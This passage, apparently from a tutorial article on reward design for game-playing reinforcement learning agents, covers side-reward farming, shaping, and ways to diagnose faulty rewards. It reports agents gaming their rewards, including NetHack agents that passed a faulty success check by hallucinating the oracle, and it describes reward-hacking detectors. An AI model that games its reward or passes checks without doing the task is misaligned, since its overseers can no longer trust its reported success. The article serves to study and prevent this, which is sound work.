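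Agents could still be rewarded for attempting something rather than achieving it. When the researchers changed the instructions to prefer agents that engage in combat, "You miss the newt." was among the messages with the highest rewards, though kills still rose by about 150%.

In a harder task, agents got 50 points for standing near the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on only that reward, or only the language model's reward, never found the oracle, but those trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

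When Klissarov and colleagues watched these agents play, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. A successful game went as follows:

1. The agent survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, after which other monsters appear on the screen as random creatures and characters.
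3. It finds a monster and stays close without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
4. If the agent survives and is still hallucinating, the monster may eventually take on the appearance of the oracle.

The program that awards the 50 points only checks whether the oracle's symbol is next to the agent on the screen, so it counted the disguised monster as a success.

This differs from farming because the agent pursued the reward for winning. The side reward taught it to survive long enough to pass the task's check by hallucinating the oracle. Increasing the reward for winning, the usual fix for farming, would not help, because the agent would also get the larger reward for hallucinating.

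Klissarov and colleagues call it misalignment by composition when two rewards produce acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour together. The combination may matter less than the name suggests. The check was faulty from the start, and agents trained on the task reward alone were not skilled enough to get far enough to exploit it. Another source of skill, such as human demonstrations, might have exposed the same flaw.

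The researchers also tried a version of the task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still did well, though their success rate was lower. They could evidently find the real oracle, but the faulty check had made it easier to succeed without doing so.

Rewording the language model's prompt while keeping its meaning nearly the same had a similar effect, even with the faulty check left in place. Agents trained with the new prompt went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The two prompts did not produce significantly different results when the goal was a high score, so a designer who compared them only on that task would not have known that one of them led to hallucination.

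## How to find out that an agent is not playing to win

A designer can catch many faulty rewards with arithmetic before training starts. Other faults appear only when an agent finds something the designer didn't foresee, like the wild Zubats in Pokémon Red that kept healing themselves. To catch these faults, the designer needs good records of the training run.

### Scoring a few plays by hand

The easiest check is to write out some complete plays of the game, step by step, and add up the reward each one earns. These should include a quick win, a slower win and the highest-scoring play the designer can think of that farms side rewards. If ranking the plays by total reward gives a different order from the designer's own ranking, the reward function is wrong.

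The table does this for the ten-cell corridor, with 1 point per kill, 10 for the exit and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Play | From kills | From the exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one enemy, then walk out | 1.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Kill two enemies, then walk out | 1.9 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Stay in cell 4 and kill every new enemy | 19.8 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Walk into the first enemy and die | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who wants quick wins would rank the plays in the order of the table, with farming and dying tied as failures, but the totals put farming first and the slower win ahead of the quick one. The separate columns show which term to change. If each kill earns 0.1 points, the totals become 9.2, 8.9, 2.0 and 0, which is the right order.

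Knox knows of no more powerful way to find a faulty reward than to compare the total rewards for different behaviours. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0, so the reward favours the crash.

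The comparison works only if the farming play runs long enough. Its first 50 steps contain ten kills, worth 7.8 points, which is less than the quick win scores, so a designer who stopped there would approve the reward. Farming overtakes the quick win only at step 74, with the fifteenth kill.

The totals also have to use the reward that the learning algorithm receives, which may differ from the one the designer wrote. Some training programs clip rewards, cutting any reward above a fixed maximum down to that maximum. If the maximum is 1, the exit in the corridor is worth no more than one kill.

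Knox also suggests calculating how many steps it takes for discounting to reduce a reward's value by 90%. The formula is $\ln 0.1 / \ln \gamma$, which gives 229 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 2,300 at 0.999. If a win usually takes much longer than that, the reward for winning barely affects the agent's early choices.

This method only tests plays that somebody has thought of. A person checking the CoastRunners score by hand would have needed to know about the lagoon to find the problem.

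### Eight checks for common mistakes

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for mistakes in reward functions. Knox and colleagues wrote the checks for self-driving cars but suspect that the same mistakes are common in other tasks. Most of the checks are easy to apply to games.

| What to look for | Example from a game |
|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour that should help, instead of for outcomes | A point for every kill in the corridor |
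| A worse play that earns more than a better one | Killing enemies for ever earns more than leaving |
| More willingness to take risks than people would accept | A treasure that is worth dying for nine times in ten |
| A loophole that trained agents use | Getting hurt and healed repeatedly in Pokémon Red |
| A desired outcome that earns nothing | Winning adds nothing to the Blizzard score |
| Two terms that measure the same outcome | A Dota 2 kill also brings gold and experience |
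| Changing the reward until trained agents do better | Adjusting the points per kill after each training run |
| An incomplete description of the task | OpenAI's CoastRunners post omits the discount factor |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. The last four are warnings, and a designer may have a good answer to them, such as OpenAI Five's penalty for kills.

The risk check needs a short calculation. The designer takes a safe option and a gamble, and works out what chance of success would make their returns equal. Suppose a completed drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. If the chance of completing the drive is $p$, the gamble equals staying parked when

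$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0,$$

so $p = 5/6$. A car that crashes on one drive in ten therefore still does better by setting off, with an average return of 4. Most people would rather it stayed parked, so this reward function fails, even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly. For a game, this is the calculation already made for the treasure in the side room.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or passing other vehicles. The researchers had enough detail on nine reward functions to compare a parked car with one that drives halfway and crashes, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. The survey can't show how often game rewards fail, because it covers only driving, but it does show that experienced researchers publish reward functions without making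 a comparison that takes a few minutes.

### Turning the comparison into a number

With more than a handful of plays, it becomes hard to judge by eye how well two rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one play. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

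$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

The four corridor plays make six pairs. Both rankings place the two wins above dying, but they order three other pairs in opposite ways. Only the designer's ranking ties the sixth pair, farming and dying. The coefficient is therefore $(2-3)/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or about −0.18. With 0.1 points per kill, it rises to 0.91. It can't reach 1 as long as the designer considers the two failures equally bad and one earns more than the other.

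Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. They used Hungry Thirsty, a game on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, so it should eat whenever it can. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

The participants saw a ranking of 12 plays and chose which of two reward functions matched it better. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. With the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. They also found the task less demanding.

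This test was favourable because the researchers produced the ranking from the game's true measure, so it contained no mistakes and took the participants no time to make. The participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted reward functions for an agent that had to land on a pad. Agents trained with the adjusted functions landed there 63% of the time if the person had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

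The coefficient is less useful for finding agents that don't play to win, a more serious weakness, because it weights every pair equally. Suppose a designer ranks 12 plays, with three wins at the top, a farming play fourth and eight other failures below. If the reward function keeps this order but moves the farming play to first, 63 of the 66 pairs still agree and the coefficient is 0.91. Yet an agent that maximises this reward would choose farming over all three wins. If the set contains no farming play, the coefficient can be 1. It therefore helps to check separately which play the reward function ranks first.

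Muslimani and colleagues recommend using widely varied plays, and they took theirs from agents partly trained on various reward functions. Such agents can produce plays that the designer would not have thought of. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 plays correlated highly with scores from 1,200, though a large game with many ways to farm side rewards would probably need more than 12.

### What happens when experts tune rewards by trial and error

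Most designers train an agent, look at how it does, change the reward and try again, rather than comparing plays in advance. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. Most were graduate students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

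The researchers judged the submitted rewards using value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy by repeatedly improving an estimate of every state's value. This tests the reward alone, because no agent has to learn from it. They counted a reward as valid if its policy avoided hunger as well as one calculated from the exact goal.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants had valid rewards. When food and water were as far apart as possible, only 47% did. The rest had written rewards whose best policy does not do the task properly in every layout. A longer walk makes the goal harder to reach but leaves the side rewards just as easy to collect, in the same way that moving the corridor's exit further away raises the break-even win reward. Designers who check a reward only on an easy level can miss the fault.

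One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this is rarely thirsty, so it gets 0.3 points on most steps. An agent that goes to eat gets 1 point per step, but it becomes thirsty after about ten steps and then loses 1 point per step on the way back to the water. The water can be nine steps away, so the agent can lose nearly all the points it gained by eating.

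That participant had ranked the four situations from best to worst and given them numbers to match. Most of the others had done the same, with 83% describing something similar and only 30% mentioning how rewards add up over time. The four numbers were in a sensible order but didn't account for how long an agent can stay in each situation. Adding up the rewards from a complete play would have revealed the mistake.

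Trial and error also fits the reward to one learner. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with three standard algorithms on every reward function the participants had tried. Twenty-two participants had tried more than one reward and had a final reward that was valid in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one algorithm. One person rejected a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over a million steps of training, and submitted one that gave about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

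A larger experiment ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with each. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a good result with one discount factor is little reason to trust the same reward with another. All these results come from one small game, but larger games give designers more room for the same mistakes and usually make it impossible to calculate the best policy.

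### Reading the curves during training

Once training starts, the most useful thing to track is the win rate, recorded separately from the return. A rising return shows only that the agent is getting better at collecting reward. Splitting the return by term, as in the corridor table, shows where the increase comes from. Knox recommends writing the side rewards as a separate function from the start and plotting the two totals against each other. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers with side rewards, and none described such a separation.

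| Win rate | Side rewards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | The side rewards are helping, at least so far |
| Rises | Fall | The agent is giving up side points in order to win |
| Rises, then falls | Keep rising | The agent could win and has switched to farming |
| Stays near zero | Rise, then level off | Farming pays more, or the agent has not found a way to win |
| Stays near zero | Stay near zero | The agent has learned very little |

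If an agent's win rate rises and then falls while its total return keeps going up, that is strong evidence of a faulty reward, because the agent has given up wins for something that gives more reward. If the total return falls too, training has probably become unstable and the agent has lost skills.

A win rate that stays at zero is harder to interpret, because the curve looks the same whether the agent is right not to win or hasn't discovered that winning gives a higher return. In the long corridor at $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that kills enemies by the door forever gets a return of 9.5, whatever the exit is worth. If the exit is worth 10, winning promptly gives a return of 7.4, so the agent is right to stay. With an exit worth 20, winning promptly would give 11.1, but the agent hasn't discovered this.

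To tell whether the learner is stuck or the reward is at fault, the designer needs a winning game from another source, such as a human player, a hand-written script or an earlier version of the agent. The designer then scores that game with the same reward function, discount factor and time limit. If it gets a higher return than the agent's play, the learner is stuck and needs better exploration or some demonstrations. If it gets a lower return, the reward is probably at fault.

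If nobody can supply a complete win, the designer can start some episodes close to the goal. An agent that begins in cell 9 of the ten-cell corridor needs only one step to get 10 points. If there is an enemy in cell 5, going back to farm is worth 19.8. If the agent first learns to take that step and later learns to turn back, the reward is wrong, because the agent had already learned to reach the exit.

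Logged returns can mislead because training programs often log the plain sum of rewards while the algorithm maximises the discounted sum. Suppose the exit of the long corridor is worth 50, episodes last 200 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$. The logged return would be 55 for a prompt win and 20 for farming, so a farming agent would seem to be failing to learn. But with discounting, farming at the open door is worth 0.54 and walking out only 0.26, so the agent's reward and discount factor favour farming.

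It is also easy to record episode lengths and a separate curve for each training run. An agent that farms side rewards tends to play until time runs out, so episodes that keep hitting the limit are a warning. In several of the Pokémon Red experiments, only some of the runs discovered the healing trick, and an average over all of them would have obscured it.

Training curves don't show how the agent plays. In Dota 2, a change to the network made OpenAI's agent win more often while its shaped reward stayed about the same. To see what the agent is doing differently, a person has to watch randomly chosen recordings from several stages of training.

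### Faults that appear as agents improve

A reward can look safe with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments, including traffic control, a COVID response and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise.

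Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour, and more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once agents passed a certain capability level. In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. It was supposed to shorten journeys but was rewarded for average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks learned to keep cars waiting on the ramp so that highway traffic stayed fast.

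All four sudden drops happened in the traffic and COVID simulations. The results were milder in Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane up a river and shoots at enemies. Longer training lowered the true reward with one of the game's two proxies. With the other, which the researchers called "pacifist", the proxy and the true reward stayed aligned, although some agents used a bug that stops the plane. The study is therefore good evidence that sudden drops can happen, but weak evidence that they are common in games. Designers still have a reason to measure the win rate again whenever they enlarge the network or extend the training.

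Pan and colleagues also proposed detecting such changes automatically, and tested this in the traffic and COVID simulations. A detector compares a new policy with one that people already trust and decides whether the new one behaves abnormally. Their simplest detectors measure how much the two policies differ in the actions they choose. In a game, this requires an agent that already plays to win, which the designer of an agent that farms side rewards may not have. An agent that discovers a better way of winning would also look abnormal, so a person still has to check what a flagged agent is doing.

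### Automatic detectors and their false alarms

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tried to detect reward hacking in individual episodes. The episodes came from 15 environments, including Atari games, and five learning algorithms. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% contained hacking.

A stress test changes something that an honest agent wouldn't depend on, such as a physics bug, to see whether the score changes. A designer could do this in the ten-cell corridor by stopping enemies from coming back. An agent that kills one enemy and leaves still gets 10.1, while the return drops from 19.8 to 1.0 for an agent that farms enemies. Shihab and colleagues also track the correlation between the training reward and the true measure of success, which weakens as an agent turns to hacking.

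The detection system found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. Across all the labelled episodes, those rates would mean about 375 correct alarms, 84 missed cases and 103 false alarms. With a stricter threshold, 85% to 90% of the alarms are correct, but the system finds only 65% to 70% of the hacked episodes.

These figures depend on how common hacking is. The detector raises false alarms on about 6% of honest episodes. If only 1% of episodes contained hacking and the detector worked equally well, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. The detector could still save work, since someone with 10,000 recordings would have to watch only about 700 to find about 80 real cases.

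Hacking developed gradually in 67% of the cases where it appeared, suddenly in 24%, and intermittently in the rest. A designer who checks only the finished agent could miss the intermittent cases.

In a separate experiment with 600 training runs, Shihab and colleagues found less hacking when rewards were frequent than when they were sparse. Their definition of hacking is much broader than farming side points and includes tampering with the reward itself, so the result gives no reason to think that adding points for kills makes farming less likely. An agent rewarded only for winning still has no side points to farm.

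### When the count of wins is wrong

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a well-defined true objective. The training curves have the same weakness, because a program determines what counts as a win. If that program is wrong, the win rate can rise while the agent does something else, as it did with the NetHack agents that hallucinated the oracle. A chart of their success rate would have looked like progress, and splitting the return by term would have shown the task reward coming in as intended.

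A second measurement that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can expose this kind of error. For those agents, a log of the dungeon level at each success would have shown that they were far from the real oracle. In a racing game, the designer could compare recorded finishes with the distance each boat travelled, and in a strategy game, recorded victories with the number of enemy buildings still standing.

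People should also watch a random sample of the recorded wins, not only the failures. If a tenth of the wins are false, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one false win. If one win in a hundred is false, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The viewer has to know the game well enough to recognise a false win.

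## Side rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Comparing plays by hand exposes a faulty side reward only if someone thinks of a play that exploits it. Potential-based shaping makes this search unnecessary because it leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever loops the game contains. The method was a response to well-known failures in which agents circled repeatedly to collect side rewards.

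### A bicycle and a soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal.

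The soccer agent that keeps touching the ball instead of trying to score has the same problem. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), which discuss both agents, a designer could fix the bicycle's rewards by carefully balancing their sizes, but this is tricky in practice.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If every move forward also earns a bonus of 3, then rolling forward gains 2 points overall and rolling back loses 1. The bicycle gains 1 point each time it does both, so with no limit on repetitions it can earn more than any reward for reaching the goal.

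The fix is to subtract 3 points for every move back. Rolling forward and back then earns 2 points and loses 4. The bonus and the subtraction cancel, so the net loss of 2 is the usual penalty for making two moves.

### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repayment into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the side reward

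$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the bicycle, $\Phi$ is 0 in the first position and rises by 3 with each position after it. When later rewards count for less, the factor $\gamma$ ensures that later deductions still exactly cancel the earlier side rewards.

Suppose a play passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on up to $s_N$. The discounted total of its side rewards begins

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

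The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it. Every potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the whole sum collapses, or telescopes, to

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Only the first and last states matter. All policies begin in the same state, so $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. The other term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a play ends. In an endless game, it approaches zero because $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero and the potential is bounded. The side rewards therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best.

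Klassen notes that the same holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. The shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the original reward, which meets even the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, points out that a loop can still earn some side reward. Suppose the potential is −100 everywhere except at the exit, where it is 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that stands still earns $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ point at every step, which looks like farming. After discounting, those points add up to 100 if the agent stays forever. An agent one step from the exit gets the same 100 points at once by leaving, so waiting earns it nothing extra and delays the win.

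Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any side reward of another form, there is some game in which adding it changes the best policy. In other games the same reward may be harmless. A plain bonus of 0.1 per kill is harmless in the ten-cell corridor, and a one-off treasure is harmless on the way to the exit but not in a deadly side room. The potential-based form is for designers who can't work out which kind of game they have.

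### Kills that have to be paid back

In the ten-cell corridor, let the exit be worth 10 points, let $\gamma = 0.99$, and let the potential be the number of kills so far. It drops to zero when the agent reaches the exit or dies. These are the side rewards for the quickest win:

| Steps | What the agent does | Side reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Walks to cell 4 | 0 | 0 |
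| 4 | Kills the enemy | $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$ | 0.961 |
| 5 to 9 | Walks towards the exit | $0.99 \times 1 - 1 = -0.01$ | −0.047 |
| 10 | Reaches the exit | $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$ | −0.914 |

The last column adds up to zero. The agent gains nearly a full point for the kill, loses a little of it on each later step, and loses the rest at the exit.

An agent that stays in cell 4 never reaches the exit, so it avoids the final deduction, but it still loses its gains over time. The $n$th kill earns $0.99n - (n-1)$, or $1 - 0.01n$, and each step before the next kill loses $0.01n$. The hundredth kill earns nothing, and each step of waiting after it loses one point. The table gives the discounted total so far for an agent that keeps farming.

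| Steps | Kills | With 1 point per kill | With kills as the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 100 | 19.7 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 19.8 | 0.01 |

If the agent dies after 100 steps, the final deduction of 20 points, after discounting, cancels the 7.3. The usual proof assumes an upper bound, which a kill count in an endless game lacks, but the count grows far too slowly to outweigh the discounting. Overall, leaving after one kill returns 9.1, leaving after two returns 8.7 and staying for good returns 0, the same as if only the exit were rewarded. OpenAI Five's rewards followed this form only loosely, since its heroes kept the points for gold they had spent.

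If the side rewards all cancel out in the end, their benefit has to come from timing, because the agent gets feedback on a useful step at once instead of at the end of the game. The size of this benefit depends on the potential. Klassen shows that the ideal potential is the state's true value, meaning the return the agent can expect from that state with the best play.

In the corridor, once the enemy is behind the agent, cell 9 is worth 10 points and cell 8 is worth 9.9. With these values as potentials, stepping right from cell 8 earns $0.99 \times 10 - 9.9 = 0$, and stepping left from cell 9 earns $0.99 \times 9.9 - 10$, or about −0.2. The agent would play well without looking ahead, because every wasted step loses points immediately and good steps earn 0.

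A designer can often estimate the true values roughly, though one who knew them exactly wouldn't need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues tested such an estimate in a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, where the agent had to pick up flags in order, the potential rose with each flag. The kill count is a poor potential because it gives a state with 20 kills a far higher value than a state with one, even if both are equally far from the exit.

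### Where the guarantee stops

The proof holds only if the potential is zero at the end of every play, which early work on the method did not make clear. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two ways to finish. One earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential zero, the first is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending that earns nothing whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

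The same mistake would change the best policy in the corridor. If the programmer leaves the potential at the number of kills when the agent reaches the exit, the agent keeps its points. Leaving after one kill then returns 10.0, but the best policy is to kill ten enemies first, which returns 11.6. An earlier fix by Grześ zeroed the side reward for the final step instead of zeroing the final potential. This also fails because the agent still keeps the potential of the state just before the end.

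A time limit counts as an ending, so the state where time runs out must have a potential of zero on that occasion. The same state can have its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another play. If the limit exists only to restart training, though, the game has not really ended, and the potential should keep its usual value.

The agent also needs to see whatever the potential depends on. Suppose it sees the corridor but not its kill count. The sum still telescopes, so no policy gains an unfair advantage, but the rewards become confusing to learn from. The same attack on the same screen earns 0.99 the first time and 0.80 the twentieth. Walking out earns 9 points after one kill and loses 10 after twenty, and the agent can't tell which to expect. Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee should be claimed only for a description of the game that includes this information.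 The simplest fix is to show the kill count on the screen.

Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a flawed reward, because it preserves the best policy under that reward. The targets in CoastRunners were part of the game's own score, so it is slightly misleading for Krakovna and colleagues to treat them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. If circling was the best policy under that score, adding potential-based rewards would have preserved it. The designers would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing before adding potential-based rewards for progress along the course.

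### A safe reward can still teach badly

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy, or find it sooner. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora worked out how shaping affects algorithms that keep a table of estimated returns, one for each action in each state. An agent that starts with every estimate at zero and receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping reward and starts with each estimate at $\Phi(s)$. For most common ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave identically.

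A potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. If the potential is the kill count, the agent initially rates states with more kills as better, so it may farm kills for a long time before learning that another policy is better.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved a similar result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. From any state $s$, the side rewards still to come add up to $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does next, so they favour no action over another. The updates are the same on average as without shaping, but they can be noisier, particularly if the potential is much higher than what the agent currently earns. The proof covers updates based on the total reward to the end of the episode, so algorithms that rely on their own estimates of future reward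 may still benefit from shaping.

Results with neural networks are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study with a humanoid robot, reports that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary side rewards. That fits the theory, since multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change the best policy, while raising a plain kill bonus from 0.1 to 1 was enough to change the best policy in the corridor example. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential made neural-network agents learn better, although in theory it should make no difference.

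Gupta and colleagues report much worse results in two standard tasks, mountain car (which Knox and Stone also used) and CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared three ways of using a designer's bonus: adding it directly, putting it through the shaping formula, and using their own method, BARFI. Some bonuses rewarded actions that matched a good policy and others rewarded actions that matched a bad one. Higher scores are better.

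| Method | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | Mountain car, good advice | Mountain car, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Bonus in the shaping formula | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In CartPole, the shaping formula failed with good advice and performed perfectly with bad advice, because the bonuses depended on the agent's action, while a potential may depend only on the state. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't cover this test. When the potential includes the action, the remaining side rewards add up to minus the potential of the action the agent is about to take, so taking the recommended action carries a penalty and ignoring the advice doesn't. This pushes the agent away from whatever the advice recommends, which helps only when the advice is bad.

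These scores show the risk of misusing the formula, but they aren't evidence against the theorem. The speed bonus in mountain car is harder to dismiss because speed is part of the car's state. If the potential depended only on speed, the guarantee applied even though the agent never learned the task. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that the best strategy stays the same, not that the agent will learn it.

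BARFI learns how much of the designer's bonus to use. It trains a policy on a blend of the original reward, the bonus and a learned correction, with weights that can vary from state to state. It then measures how well the policy does on the original reward alone, adjusts the blend to improve that score, and trains again. It also adjusts the discount factor, with a bias toward low values, which favours blends that give the agent prompt feedback.

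In a small grid, an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 each time it enters the centre square. Adding the bonus directly to the reward can lead the agent to circle the centre. BARFI learned to penalise the centre instead. It also made progress with a simulated running robot when the researchers made the penalty for effort four times larger, while the standard methods made none.

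BARFI still uses the original reward to judge each blend. If an agent never wins under any blend, they all score the same, and the outer loop has no basis for adjusting the blend. BARFI therefore suits games where side rewards distract an agent that can win better than it suits games like NetHack.

### Novelty bonuses with repayment

Novelty bonuses are hard to handle with potentials because they depend on what the agent has already seen, and an agent can stay indefinitely at a source of endless novelty. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based form. The agent receives each bonus as usual, then loses the accumulated total on the last step of the episode, scaled up to offset the discounting. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 point on the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a deduction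 of 2.7 points on the last.

Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in two small grid games, one with a locked door and a key, the other with a path beside a cliff. It kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training. The guarantee holds only for games that end, and only if the bonus for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

An agent has difficulty connecting a large deduction at the end of a long episode to the steps that caused it. Bahrpeyma recounts that the same research group later allowed the deductions to be spread over the episode, provided that every bonus is deducted in full by the end and none is deducted before the agent receives it.

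Their 2025 method drops the schedule for taking bonuses back. It uses the agent's estimates to judge whether an action is worse than usual by the original reward. If it is, the method lowers the novelty bonus until the action is also worse with the bonus included. Otherwise, it raises the bonus where needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, this version kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, while the earlier conversions did no better than unmodified bonuses. The method's guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

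### Sorting methods by their guarantees

Many current methods change the side reward during training, as the agent's estimates improve or its surroundings become familiar. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review sorts these methods by the strongest property anyone has proved for each. The table gives the main distinctions.

| What the method guarantees | Example |
|---|---|
| The best policies stay exactly the same | Potential-based shaping |
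| The agent ends up with the right policy as the side reward's influence fades | A designer's initial beliefs about rewards, which count for less as evidence comes in |
| A weaker proved result, such as coming within any chosen distance of the best return | A bounded potential that rises steadily as the agent learns |
| No such proof, but the method uses results on the original task to adjust the reward | Tuning the weight of each side reward by the win rate |

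The first row includes potentials that change during training. Each step must subtract the old state's potential as it stood when the agent left that state, and add the new state's potential as it stood on arrival. Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later, when the potentials may have changed. Suppose a state's potential has risen from 1 to 5 since the agent stood still there. If the program updates only the new state's potential in the formula, the stored step now earns $0.99 \times 5 - 1 = 3.95$ points for doing nothing. Updating both potentials gives −0.05, which removes the bonus, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

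Bahrpeyma also distinguishes rewards that designers add to the original reward from rewards that replace it. The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies directly only to added rewards. The reward models of Ibarz and colleagues replaced the Atari scores, so training had no original reward whose best strategy a potential-based reward could preserve.

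## Training methods that keep winning as the goal

Potential-based shaping makes side rewards safe by changing how the agent earns them. Other methods keep ordinary side rewards, even badly balanced ones, and let the agent learn from them early on, but wins and losses determine its final policy.

### Action guidance in μRTS

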